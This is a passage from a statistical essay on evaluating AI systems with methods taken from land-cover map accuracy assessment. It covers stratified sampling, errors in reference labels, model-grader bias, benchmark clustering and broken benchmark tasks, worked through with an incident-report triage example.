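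The researchers therefore built a stratum of places where mistakes were likely. They compared three older water maps, and expected any new map to be right where all three showed land or all three showed water. They put the places where the maps disagreed into the error-prone stratum. They drew half of their sample of 2,400 pixels from it, and could use 1,030 of those.

They calculated that a pixel in a simple random sample had a 0.2% chance of being water that their new map had missed. With strata for mapped land and mapped water, the chance fell to 0.1%. With the error-prone stratum, it rose to 3.5%. In a sample of 2,000 pixels, the expected number of such mistakes would be 4, 2 and 70, respectively.

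Within the error-prone stratum, the maps differed far more in how much of the water they found than in overall accuracy. One radar map found 23% of the water there, while the researchers' own map found 75%. The stratum was large, with about three-quarters as much area as all the world's inland water.

Missed cases also make estimates unstable, because each one found in a large stratum stands for many others. *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates* (Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues, 2020) warns that a country can therefore fail to prove that it has reduced deforestation, and lose payments that depend on the proof. Tyukavina and colleagues' protocol includes a worked example from Nepal. Assessors checked 100 places in each of six strata and estimated that 2.9% of the country had lost forest. They found one place with forest loss in the stratum mapped as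 permanently unforested, which covers 46% of Nepal, and that place contributed about a sixth of the national estimate. The standard error was a fifth of the estimate. To halve it, the assessors needed a total sample of about 1,370 places, 1,000 of them in two large strata mapped as stable.

To fix this, Olofsson and his co-authors split the large stratum so that most of the missed cases fall into a small part of it. The company could do this if it had a second AI system. Suppose the second system would have escalated 1,000 of the 9,500 unmarked reports, and 150 of the 190 missed incidents are among them. If officers read 100 of those 1,000 reports and 100 of the other 8,500, they can expect to find 15 or 16 missed incidents instead of 4. The standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from 94 to 68. Without the split, officers would have to read nearly twice as many unmarked reports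 to get the same standard error.

The evaluator must still sample the stratum that looks easy. Two systems may overlook the same incident, just as three old maps may omit the same lake, and only a sample from that stratum can reveal the error. In the Nepal example, the allocation formula assigned no places to the core of the forest because the first 100 places sampled there had shown no loss. The protocol advises replacing the observed loss of zero with a very small guess, so that every part of the country keeps some chance of selection.

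The company has no second system, so it keeps its two strata of 200.

### Test sets with the wrong proportions

A stratified sample gives misleading results if the evaluator leaves out the weights, and many map-makers have no weights to use. They build a test set from whatever labelled places they have, and the class they are mapping often makes up a much larger share of the test set than of the region. In *The illusion of success*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested one map on a series of test sets with different shares of the mapped class. A larger share raised user's accuracy and overall accuracy but hardly changed producer's accuracy. They then recalculated the figures for 42 earlier maps using the true proportions. For nearly 60% of the maps, the reported user's accuracy was 10% too high, and about one in ten had errors of more than 25%.

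To see why, suppose a different system escalates 90% of serious incidents and 5% of all other reports. In a test with 200 serious and 200 ordinary reports, it would escalate 180 serious reports and 10 ordinary ones, so 95% of its escalations would be justified. In a year of real use with 500 serious and 9,500 ordinary reports, it would escalate 450 serious reports and 475 ordinary ones, so only 49% of its escalations would be justified. Producer's accuracy is 90% in both cases because it depends only on the serious reports.

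Xiao and colleagues conclude that a test set should have the same proportions as the real region. That is a safe rule for assessors who won't weight the results, but those who know the selection probabilities can use weights instead. Weighting can't correct for examples that are untypical of their class. If the developer's 200 serious reports all came from a training manual, the developer couldn't calculate from them how the system handles the badly written ones.

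### Benchmark items, related questions and repeated runs

Most AI benchmarks are more like those improvised test sets than a probability sample. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, describes a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, but only 7% of the articles relied on random sampling alone. Many developers take their questions from exams or existing datasets because these are easy to get, so their scores measure performance on those questions rather than on the larger set.

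Sampling at random from an existing benchmark doesn't fix this. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) ran models on items from 56 benchmarks, drawing 1,000 items at random from most of the larger ones. The random draw supports claims about each full benchmark, but how well the benchmark represents the world still depends on how its developers built it.

Some evaluators plan for rare cases. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes a set of 19,535 items that researchers assembled from existing benchmarks. They gave 70% of the weight to the difficulty levels observed in the source material and spread the other 30% evenly over all levels, so that very demanding items would appear. This serves the same purpose as oversampling a small stratum. A plain average over the items would therefore give very demanding items more weight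 than their share of the source material.

Benchmarks also contain clusters, even when nobody chose cluster sampling. A reading test may ask 16 questions about one passage, and a system that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a standard error that allows for this. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from the score on each question, then adds up the differences for each passage. She squares each passage's total, adds the squares, takes the square root of the sum and divides by the total number of questions. If mistakes bunch together in some passages, the totals are large, and so is the standard error.

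Miller tried this with real results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 3.05 times as large as the usual formula gave, so the questions provided only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Evaluators therefore have to calculate the correction rather than guess it, and can use software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026). The paper that introduces *evalci* links the threefold increase to repeated runs of one item, but Miller measured it on related questions.

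The company drew reports one at a time from a complete list, so it does not need this correction for a claim about that list, even if reports from the same site are alike. Map-makers long had the same worry about neighbouring pixels, but Stehman and Foody explain that map-makers do not need to space sample points apart. The correction is necessary when whole groups enter the sample together, as the questions about a passage do.

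Groups should also stay together when a developer divides data between training and testing. Several mapping studies found that measured accuracy was too high when pixels from one cluster were in both sets. A paraphrase of a training question in an AI test set is likely to inflate accuracy in the same way.

Repeated runs are another kind of cluster. Because an AI system's answers vary, evaluators often run each item several times and average the results. Miller separates the two sources of chance variation. Let *V* be the variance in difficulty between items, *R* the average variance between runs of the same item, *K* the number of runs and *n* the number of items. The standard error is then:

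√[ (*V* + *R*/*K*)/*n* ]

More runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, the system's chance of success is spread evenly across items from 0 to 100%, which makes *V* 1/12 and *R* 1/6. With 400 items and one run each, the standard error is 2.5 points. Ten runs per item reduce it to 1.6 points, and no number of runs can reduce it below 1.4. An evaluator who treated the ten runs as 4,000 separate cases would report 0.8 points, half the true figure. She would need 4,000 different items to actually reach 0.8 points. That may cost much more, because each new item needs a reference label and repeated runs need no new ones.

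A larger sample doesn't remove errors that come from the grader either. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied evaluations graded by an AI model. Results changed with the choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions. The usual standard errors didn't include this variation and were 53 to 70% too small in his applications.

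### When nobody can list the tasks

Unlike the company, which has a complete list of its reports, the developer of a general-purpose AI model has no list of everything people might ask it to do. One could object that probability sampling works for maps only because land is finite and a computer can number every pixel.

But map-makers also sample populations that they can't list. A region contains infinitely many points, and an assessor who checks points instead of pixels needs only the region's boundary and a way to pick random coordinates inside it. Evaluators can sometimes do the same. For example, a program that fills templates with random numbers can draw a probability sample from a set of arithmetic problems too large to list.

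The more serious difference is that land has an agreed unit of measure and tasks do not. One square kilometre counts for as much as another, so "90% of the area" has a definite meaning. Summarising contracts could count as one task or as thousands, and nothing about the task determines how much weight it should get relative to debugging a program. An overall accuracy for tasks therefore depends on weights that somebody has to observe, choose or assume.

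Evaluators can estimate how much weight to give each kind of request by sampling from usage logs. A random sample of last month's requests supports a claim about all of that month's requests, in the proportions users made them. This is the closest equivalent to a land-cover assessment and the best option for a system already in use. However, there are no logs before release, and privacy rules may exclude some requests from sampling. The logs also reflect what people believed the old system could do. If users learned not to trust it with legal questions, the sample will contain few of them, even though a better system might attract many.

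Evaluators can set the weights for a fixed list of tasks. A hospital could list the 40 kinds of letter its doctors write, collect real cases of each and decide how much each kind should count. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI evaluation. It fixes the strata, or kinds of task, in advance and takes their target mixture from outside the test. The resulting claim about performance is clear and readers can check it, but it covers only the tasks on the list. Because the weights are a choice, the evaluator should also publish the result for each stratum, so that a hospital with a different mix of letters can apply its own weights.

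The remaining option is a model-based claim, which relies on an assumption about the items instead of random selection. Miller's formulas assume that the questions in a benchmark were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population of questions. The standard error then describes how well the score estimates the average over that population. In a report for NIST, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) build such a model explicitly. Their framework separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. According to a summary by the news site Executive Gov, benchmark accuracy measures performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy estimates performance on a broader population of similar questions.

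The margin of error depends on whether the result describes only the tested items or the wider population. In the example with 400 items and ten runs each, the standard error was 1.6 points for the wider population. It is about 0.6 points for those 400 items alone, because the choice of items then adds no uncertainty. The larger figure is the correct one for a claim about a general ability.

A model-based claim is weakest where it assumes that the unseen questions are "similar" to the tested ones. If developers wrote their questions from memory, or dropped the ones that existing models answered easily, the claim covers only questions the same people would have produced in the same way, which may have little in common with what users ask. The standard error doesn't account for this, because it measures only how much the score would change with another set of questions of the same kind. Map-makers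 also have to rely on a statistical model when they lack a probability sample, and they don't always draw one, even though the region they map is finite. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products* (Sialelli, Young and colleagues, 2026) compares a global cropland map, whose makers checked it against a probability sample, with a map of tree heights, whose makers evaluated it only against their own test set.

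A model-based claim is still useful for comparing systems before release, when there are no logs and no agreed list of tasks. The evaluator should state the assumption clearly enough for a reader to dispute it, for example, "these results apply to other tasks only if those tasks resemble the exam questions we used." She should prefer logs or a bounded list whenever the report will support a decision about a particular use.

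The company's sample supports a claim about the 10,000 reports it received this year without a statistical model. But managers want to know whether the safety team can stop reading reports next year. Next year's reports had no chance of being selected, so any answer depends on the assumption that they will be like this year's.

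## Establishing the right answers

The safety officers now have 400 reports to read, and their verdicts will be the reference labels. Stehman and Foody point out that map assessments count every disagreement as an error in the map, even though the map may be right and the reference label wrong. If the company does the same, it will count the officers' mistakes as the system's errors.

### Three rules for reference labels

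Map-makers require reference labels to be more accurate than the labels under test. The people who produce the reference labels must work independently of the map and must not know what it shows.

An assessor can meet the first rule by using better information, such as a field visit or a sharper image, or by having an expert study the map-maker's own images more closely than the algorithm did. Similarly, an officer can work from the same report as the AI system if she judges it more reliably than the system does. Her label will be better still if she can also phone the site or look up the repair records.

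This rule becomes harder to meet as AI systems improve. Suppose a system gets 97% of reports right, the officers get 95% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 7.7% of reports, and the officer will be wrong in almost two-thirds of those. Even a perfect system would score only 95% when marked against the officers' answers.

For independence, Tyukavina and colleagues grade assessments on three levels, which carry over to AI evaluation fairly directly:

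| Independence | Land-cover map | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | The map-maker tests the map on labels set aside from the training data | The developer tests the system on labels set aside from its training data |
| Middle | Interpreters label a separate sample without seeing the map, but belong to the map-maker's team | The developer's staff label new cases without seeing the system's answers |
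| Highest | Interpreters do the same for a separate organisation | An outside evaluator labels new cases without seeing the system's answers |

They advise against the lowest level, because the test labels will contain mistakes like those the algorithm learned from, which will probably make accuracy look too high. Stehman and Foody are more relaxed about who does the labelling, because they think the team that made the map often has the most expertise and the strongest incentive to get the labels right, and outsiders can recheck the work if the team publishes its sample locations. The company can't publish its incident reports, so it has more reason to bring in officers who didn't help build the system.

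The officers can judge a report without knowing whether the system escalated it. They should read the original report rather than the system's summary, because a summary that leaves out an injury would lead them to repeat the system's mistake. The comparison with maps applies here, but it does not apply to outputs such as summaries or code, which graders must see in order to mark. For these outputs, the evaluator can hide only which system produced them and how other graders marked them.

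Tyukavina and colleagues also want the response design to serve as a manual for the interpreters, with definitions of typical cases and rules for doubtful ones. The company's manual would have to specify whether a near miss can count as serious and what an officer should do with a report too vague to judge.

### How far experts disagree

Even with a manual, experts label the same cases differently. Tyukavina and colleagues cite Powell and colleagues (2004), whose expert image interpreters disagreed on about 30% of cases, and another study in which disagreement reached about 40%. Radoux, Waldner and Bogaert (2019), in *How response designs and class proportions affect the accuracy of validation data*, put the typical accuracy of interpreting aerial and satellite photographs at 80%. These figures are consistent, since two interpreters choosing between two classes will disagree on 32% of cases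 if each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated.

Some mistakes come from lapses of attention during long, monotonous work, and a second interpreter can catch these. Others come from misreading images, and training can reduce them. Radoux and colleagues studied a third source, the difficulty of estimating how much of a mixed pixel each class covers. If "forest" means at least 70% tree cover, a pixel with 69% is hard to label however skilled the interpreter is. They found that interpreters could do 50 to 75% less labelling by spending little time on obvious pixels and more on those near a threshold. The company could do something similar by sending a report to a second officer whenever the first is unsure. It should still have a random few of the other reports reread, because a confident officer can be wrong.

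Disagreement also varies greatly between classes. *Quality control and assessment of interpreter consistency* (Pengra, Stehman and colleagues, 2019) examined interpreters in a US national monitoring programme. According to Tyukavina and colleagues, the interpreters agreed on 88% of cases overall, with agreement of 94% for water but only 46% for disturbed land. Agreement was generally higher for common classes such as tree cover than for rare ones such as wetland.

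Rare classes would show low agreement even if they were no harder to recognise. Suppose 50 of 1,000 places have changed, and two interpreters each label about 95% of places correctly and make their mistakes independently. The first finds 47 or 48 of the real changes and mistakenly records changes at about as many unchanged places. The second confirms nearly all of the real changes but almost none of the mistaken ones. So when one interpreter records a change, the other agrees only half the time, although they agree on about 90% of places overall. The effect should be smaller for water, which also covers little land, because presumably few interpreters mistake anything else for it.

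An evaluator should report agreement separately for each class, because two officers could agree on 90% of incident reports and still disagree on half of those that either calls serious.

### How a small error in the labels distorts the result

Foody (2010), in *Assessing the accuracy of land cover change with imperfect ground reference data*, calculated how such mistakes affect an accuracy assessment. In one of his simulations, 20% of the land has changed. The map correctly labels 90% of the changed pixels and 90% of the unchanged ones, and the reference data correctly label 95% of each. The errors are independent within each group, meaning that the reference label is no more likely to be wrong where the map is wrong than where it is right.

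In 1,000 pixels, 200 have changed. The map shows 180 of those changes and misses 20. It classifies 720 of the 800 unchanged pixels correctly and wrongly shows change on the other 80. The reference labels are wrong for 5% of each group:

| What happened and what the map shows | Pixels | Reference label "change" | Reference label "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed, and the map shows change | 180 | 171 | 9 |
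| Changed, but the map shows no change | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Unchanged, but the map shows change | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| Unchanged, and the map shows no change | 720 | 36 | 684 |
| Total | 1,000 | 230 | 770 |

The assessor doesn't know what really happened, so she works from the reference labels. She counts 230 changed pixels and reports a prevalence of 23% instead of the true 20%. The map shows change on 171 + 4 = 175 of them, which gives a producer's accuracy of 175/230, or 76.1%, when the true figure is 90%. She believes the map missed 55 changes, but 36 of those pixels never changed and the map labelled them correctly. Foody notes that many map-makers aim for 85%, so she might reject a map that exceeds the target.

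For other cases, let *θ* be the true prevalence, *P* and *Q* the map's accuracy on changed and unchanged pixels, and *r* and *s* the accuracy of the reference labels on the same two groups. Measured producer's accuracy is then:

[ *θPr* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *Q*)(1 − *s*) ] / [ *θr* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *s*) ]

The distortion grows as the class becomes rarer. If only 5% of the land had changed and everything else stayed the same, measured producer's accuracy would fall to 50% and measured prevalence would be 9.5%, nearly double the true value. Foody warns that a method may therefore seem to work well in a region with a lot of change and badly in a region with little, even though only the prevalence differs. In an extreme case, which Tyukavina and colleagues quote from his later work, reference labels with 80% accuracy make a class that covers 0.5% of the land appear to cover 20.3%.

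Most of the distortion comes from common cases that are wrongly given the rare label. In another of Foody's simulations, the reference labels missed 20% of the real changes but never recorded a false one, and the measured producer's accuracy matched the true value exactly.

The company faces this problem with the reports its system left unmarked. Suppose 4 of the 200 in the sample describe serious incidents, and the officers recognise all 4 but also call 2% of the ordinary reports serious. They will count about 8 missed incidents instead of 4, and the company's estimate for the year will rise from 190 to about 376.

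A second officer should therefore check every "serious" verdict in the sample, including those on reports that the system escalated. An officer who rechecks only the verdicts that contradict the system can remove apparent errors by the system but never discover new ones. Foody warns that this shortcut may make a classifier look better than it is.

### When the labels share the system's mistakes

Errors in the reference labels usually make a system look worse than it is if they are independent of the system's own errors. If the labels are wrong in the same places as the system, it looks better than it is.

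Foody shows both effects with a map that is right about 80% of changed and unchanged pixels, and reference labels that are right about 90%. As before, 200 of 1,000 pixels have changed. The map shows 160 of those changes, so its true producer's accuracy is 80%, and it wrongly shows change on another 160 pixels. If the reference labels are wrong only on pixels the map also got wrong, both miss 20 real changes and both record 80 false ones. The reference labels then show 260 changes, of which the map shows 240, so producer's accuracy appears to be 92.3%. With the same number of independent errors, it would appear to be 61.5%. An assessor who knows only that her labels are 90% accurate can't tell whether her result is 12.3 points too high or 18.5 points too low.

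Errors shared by a map and the reference labels can also reverse a ranking. Radoux and Bogaert (2020), in *About the Pitfall of Erroneous Validation Data*, simulated six maps with known accuracies from 79.8% to 93.3%. For each map, they made a flawed set of reference labels by copying half of that map's mistakes and leaving every other label correct. Against each set, the map whose mistakes had been copied ranked first. When the copied mistakes came from the worst map, about 90% of the labels were still correct, but the worst map scored 89.8% and the best map 84.2%.

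When the two researchers used independent errors instead, every map's score fell but the order stayed the same. So an evaluator who needs only a ranking can use mediocre labels, as long as the label errors are unrelated to any of the systems.

AI evaluators can introduce shared errors in several ways. If a model drafts the answer key and people correct it, any mistake they overlook will favour that model. A model used as the grader may also share errors with the model it grades.

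### Model graders

Self-preference is a model grader's tendency to favour its own outputs or similar ones. It works like the copied mistakes in Radoux and Bogaert's simulation, because whatever leads a model to write a bad argument may also lead it to mark that argument as good.

Suppose systems A and B each give acceptable answers 70% of the time, and the grader passes all the acceptable answers. The grader is built on the same model as A, and it passes 40% of A's bad answers but only 10% of B's. A will score 82% and B 73%, and a larger test will only make this false lead look more certain.

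An evaluator can check whether the grader's error rates differ between systems by having people mark a random sample of outputs blind. For each system, she then calculates how often the grader passed work that people rejected and how often it failed work that they accepted. With 100 outputs from each system, she would have about 30 bad answers from each, enough to detect a difference as large as the grader passing 40% of one system's bad answers and 10% of the other's. To detect a difference between 15% and 10%, she would need more than 1,000 outputs from each system.

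A grader from another developer may show less self-preference, but models trained on much of the same text may still make the same mistakes. Messing also found that results changed with the choice of grading model, which is another reason to be careful. Tyukavina and colleagues advise against using any automatic reference labels for maps. Few AI evaluators could afford to follow that rule, so they need people to check the automatic grades.

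### A hundred excellent labels or ten thousand ordinary ones

More labels reduce sampling error but not the bias from wrong labels. Tyukavina and colleagues, drawing on Radoux and Bogaert's work, report that 100 reference labels with 99% accuracy gave a better estimate of a map's overall accuracy than 10,000 labels with 95% accuracy.

For example, suppose a two-class map has a true accuracy of 90% and the errors are independent. The 10,000 ordinary labels agree with the map on about 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 86%, of pixels, so the bias is 4 points. The standard error is 0.3 points. With the 100 excellent labels, the bias is 0.8 points and the standard error is 3.1. Combining the two in the usual way, as the square root of the sum of their squares, gives a typical error of 4.0 points for the 10,000 labels and 3.2 for the 100.

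Tyukavina and colleagues conclude that it is better to spend 100 times more effort on the response design than to collect 100 times more sample units. This is too strong as a general rule. If the map were only 70% accurate, the same calculation would give a typical error of about 2 points for the 10,000 labels and 4.6 for the 100, so the larger sample would give the more accurate estimate. A hundred labels also include very few cases of a rare class. Their other advice is safer. Once the bias from bad labels exceeds the margin of error, the assessor should improve the labels instead of adding more of the same quality.

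### A benchmark with broken tasks

In software benchmarks, the tests serve as the answer key, and they can be wrong too. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, which are taken from the history of real software projects, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark as well, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

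An automatic filter first examined each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own judgement before looking at the filter's analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

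Some of the faults lower scores and others raise them. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they reject code that does what the instructions ask. Others check too little and accept incomplete work. The engineers counted only 482 of the 731 tasks as sound. A model with a pass rate of 80.3% passed about 587, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. We can't tell from the score how many of these it passed with good code and how many it passed because the tests were too lenient.

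The true share of broken tasks may be higher than 30%, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag. If 5% of those were also broken, the engineers' figure would rise to 37%. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged tasks would have tested this. The filter may also miss lenient tests more often than other faults, since a model that passes a lenient test leaves no failure to investigate. The two reviews differed most on this fault, which the engineers named as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%.

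OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and notes that AI agents can now find flaws that were until recently too expensive to look for on this scale. An evaluator who uses someone else's benchmark could therefore check a random sample of its items before reporting a score.

### Judgements without an answer key

For a judgement such as whether an incident is serious, the evaluator has no tests to run and must create the reference labels another way.

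She can ask several experts to label each case independently and take the majority verdict. If three officers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five officers, it is right 94.2% of the time. Voting is especially good at removing false alarms. If each officer wrongly calls 5% of ordinary reports serious, a majority of three will do so for only 0.7%. But these gains disappear if the officers tend to make the same mistakes, for instance because the same person trained them all. Tyukavina and colleagues cite research on majority labels for maps that found more bias when interpreters were fewer, when they were less accurate and when their mistakes were more alike.

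Many map-makers prefer consensus, in which two or more interpreters label every case independently, then discuss their disagreements until they settle on a label. Discussion can bring out a detail that one of them overlooked, which a vote can't do, but one confident person can win every argument. The evaluator should keep the independent labels, because they are the only evidence of how much the interpreters disagreed before the discussion.

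She can also wait to see what happens. If a machine involved in an incident fails again within the year, that is some evidence that the incident deserved an investigation. But a dangerous near miss may, by luck, have no consequences. The system's decision also affects the outcome. An investigation may prevent the next injury, so a correct escalation can look like a false alarm.

Finally, she can pay for excellent labels on a small random subset. The company might have a panel visit the site and interview witnesses for 50 of the 400 reports. The panel's verdicts show how often the officers' labels are wrong, and whether the officers and the system tend to get the same reports wrong. She can then use these error rates to correct the results from the full sample.

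| Method | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | At least three readings of every case | Unanimous verdicts often turn out wrong when someone investigates fully |
| Discussion to consensus | At least two readings of every case, plus time to discuss | The final label nearly always matches the same person's first verdict |
| Later outcomes | Months or years of waiting | Outcomes are missing for many cases, or staff record them more carefully for escalated ones |
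| Small high-quality subset | Hours or days of work per case | The subset contains too few serious incidents to give a useful margin of error |

If the company's officers can manage only 400 readings, reading each report twice would cut the sample to 200 reports. Tyukavina and colleagues describe ways to measure disagreement with fewer readings. A second officer can reread a random part of the sample, or the company can divide the sample among the officers at random, with one reading per report. If one officer then calls 8% of her unmarked reports serious and another calls 2% of his serious, and the gap is too large to be chance, they are probably applying different standards.

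Latent class analysis is a statistical method that estimates the accuracy of several classifiers without an answer key, using the pattern of their agreements and disagreements. In Foody's simulation with four independent classifiers, its estimates of producer's accuracy were within about 3 points of the truth. When two of the four shared mistakes and the analysis did not account for this, it estimated one classifier's producer's accuracy at 61.6% when the true figure was 90.5%. Evaluators can expect the same problem with a panel of model graders, because such graders are likely to share mistakes. Foody says that researchers who use the method still need reference data.

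### When there may be no right answer

One can object that all this assumes a right answer exists. When fully informed officers disagree, calling one of them wrong would be arbitrary.

Disagreement among experts doesn't prove that a judgement has no right answer. Interpreters often disagree about disturbed land, even though something definite happened there. To find out whether a right answer exists, the evaluator can give the experts more time and information. If their verdicts converge, there probably was a right answer and the first labels were poor. If they agree on all the facts and still reach different verdicts, she should stop reporting accuracy and instead report how far the experts agree with the system and with one another.

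For places that fit more than one class, Stehman and Foody describe a five-point scale. An expert rates every possible label for a place from "absolutely wrong" to "absolutely right", with "reasonable or acceptable" in the middle. The assessor can then report how often the map shows the best label and how often it shows at least an acceptable one. The company's officers could rate "escalate" and "don't escalate" for each report in the same way.

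The company should also report how much its judges disagree. Suppose three officers judge the 200 escalated reports in the sample. All three support escalation for 130 of them, two for 35, one for 20 and none for 15. By majority vote, the user's accuracy would be 82.5%. A manager learns more from hearing that the officers unanimously supported 65% of the escalations, unanimously rejected 7.5% and were divided over the rest. She also needs to know how often one officer agrees with another to put the accuracy figure in context, just as METR's finding that maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes did for the models' scores.

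Stehman and Foody recommend keeping ambiguous cases in the analysis, including those on which experts disagree, and stating how many there are. Baig and colleagues dropped such cases in *TASTE*, keeping only pairs of proposals with a clear preference, so their result covers clear-cut choices and not research judgement in general.

Some disagreements call for a decision by the company rather than better labels. Having the officers rate severity from 1 to 10, instead of answering yes or no, may reveal that they rank the reports in much the same order but use different thresholds for a yes. In that case, managers can set the threshold, based on how many investigations they have the resources for and which risks they will accept. If the officers rank the reports differently, a shared threshold won't make their verdicts agree.

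## Building the error matrix and reading it for a decision

Suppose three safety officers have read all 400 sampled reports, and the company uses the panel's majority verdicts as its reference labels. The panel judges that 140 of the 200 marked reports and 8 of the 200 unmarked reports deserved escalation. Both results are worse than the 160 and 4 implied by the guesses the company used to plan the sample. The calculations below treat the panel's verdicts as correct.

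### From sample counts to the whole population

The raw counts make this error matrix:

| Sample counts | Deserved escalation | Did not deserve it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System marked the report | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| System left it unmarked | 8 | 192 | 200 |
| Total | 148 | 252 | 400 |

This table describes the sample, not the company's reports. Stehman advises readers to check the row totals. Real classes are rarely equally common, so equal row totals strongly suggest that someone has analysed a stratified sample as if it were a simple random one.

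To describe the population, the evaluator divides each count by its row total and multiplies the result by that row's share of the population. If *W* is the row's share, *n* the number of cases sampled from the row and *k* the count in one cell, the estimated proportion for that cell is:

*W* × *k*/*n*

For marked reports that deserved escalation, this is 0.05 × 140/200, or 3.5% of all reports. The full matrix, with the equivalent number of reports in brackets, is:

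| Share of all reports | Deserved escalation | Did not deserve it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System marked the report | 3.5% (350) | 1.5% (150) | 5% (500) |
| System left it unmarked | 3.8% (380) | 91.2% (9,120) | 95% (9,500) |
| Total | 7.3% (730) | 92.7% (9,270) | 100% (10,000) |

Tyukavina and colleagues require this second kind of matrix in an accuracy report, and Stehman and Foody suggest putting the raw counts in an appendix. Readers can calculate any other accuracy measure from the proportions. They can also merge classes by adding cells, for example if a system sorts reports into four levels of urgency and a manager cares about only two.

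The same weights are useful even after a simple random sample. If 28 of 400 randomly drawn reports happened to be marked, the marked share would be 7% in the sample but 5% among all reports. The evaluator knows the true share, so she can weight the rows back to 5% and 95%. Statisticians call this poststratification, and it usually makes the estimates more precise.

### Overall, user's and producer's accuracy

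The evaluator can now read the accuracy figures from the weighted matrix. Machine learning has other names for most of them:

| Figure | Calculation | Result and 95% margin | Name in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 3.5 + 91.2 | 94.7% ± 2.6 | Accuracy |
| User's accuracy, marked | 3.5/5 | 70% ± 6.4 | Precision |
| Producer's accuracy, deserved escalation | 3.5/7.3 | 48% ± 17 | Recall or sensitivity |
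| User's accuracy, unmarked | 91.2/95 | 96% ± 2.7 | Negative predictive value |
| Producer's accuracy, did not deserve it | 91.2/92.7 | 98.4% ± 0.3 | Specificity |

The system is right about 94.7% of reports, yet it finds fewer than half of those that deserve escalation.

An evaluator using the raw counts would have reached a very different conclusion. The sample contains 148 reports that deserved escalation, and the system marked 140 of them, which gives a producer's accuracy of 95%. But the 140 correct escalations represent 350 reports, and the 8 misses represent 380. The raw counts understate the share of misses because the company sampled marked reports 19 times as heavily as unmarked ones.

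User's accuracy is 70% with or without the weights, because it depends on a single row and every report in a row had the same chance of selection. Producer's accuracy and overall accuracy combine rows, so they need the weights. Leaving the weights out can make an estimate too low or too high. In an example from Stehman and Foody, an assessor samples 25 pixels from each of four classes. For the largest class, which covers 60% of the map, raw counts give a producer's accuracy of 70%, while the weighted estimate is 91%. For the smallest, which covers 5%, raw counts give 73%, while the weighted estimate is 43%.

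The standard errors for overall accuracy and user's accuracy come from the formula for a stratified sample given earlier. Producer's accuracy needs a different one, because the evaluator has to estimate both parts of the fraction. Let *c* be the estimated number of correct escalations and *m* the estimated number of misses, with standard errors *s* and *t*. With two strata, the formula that Olofsson and colleagues recommend reduces to:

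√( *m*²*s*² + *c*²*t*² ) / (*c* + *m*)²

Here *c* is 350, with a standard error of 500 × √(0.70 × 0.30/199), or about 16 reports, and *m* is 380, with a standard error of 9,500 × √(0.04 × 0.96/199), or about 132. The formula gives a standard error of 8.7 percentage points for producer's accuracy. The 95% margin is therefore about 17 points, and producer's accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 65%.

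Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 8 missed reports. Reading more marked reports would hardly reduce it, but reading 800 unmarked reports instead of 200 would roughly halve the margin.

### The same calculation for a deforestation map

Olofsson and colleagues work through a larger example with an invented map of forest change between 2000 and 2010. The map has 10 million pixels in four classes, and the two kinds of change cover only 3.5% of it. The assessors sample 640 pixels, with extra ones from the change classes, and three analysts examine each pixel. The columns in the middle of this table show the reference labels:

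| Map class | Share of map | Deforestation | Forest gain | Stable forest | Stable non-forest | Pixels sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deforestation | 2% | 66 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 75 |
| Forest gain | 1.5% | 0 | 55 | 8 | 12 | 75 |
| Stable forest | 32% | 1 | 0 | 153 | 11 | 165 |
| Stable non-forest | 64.5% | 2 | 1 | 9 | 313 | 325 |

Real deforestation appears in three rows of the matrix. As a share of the whole map, the estimates are:

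- mapped correctly: 0.02 × 66/75 = 1.76%
- mapped as stable forest: 0.32 × 1/165 = 0.19%
- mapped as stable non-forest: 0.645 × 2/325 = 0.40%

The total is 2.35%, so producer's accuracy for deforestation is 1.76/2.35, or 75%, with a margin of 21 points. User's accuracy is 88%, with a margin of 7 points. Adding the weighted diagonal cells gives an overall accuracy of 94.7%, with a margin of less than 2 points. The raw counts would have given a producer's accuracy of 66/69, or 96%.

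The margin is wide because the analysts found only three missed pixels, and each represents more than 19,000 pixels on the map. Producer's accuracy would have been 82% if they had found one fewer miss in the non-forest class, and 69% if they had found one more. The overall accuracy is precise because it depends mainly on 490 sample pixels from the two stable classes.

This map and the company's system have the same overall accuracy to one decimal place. But the map finds about three-quarters of the deforestation, and the system finds about half of the reports it should escalate.

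### Testing a new version on the old sample

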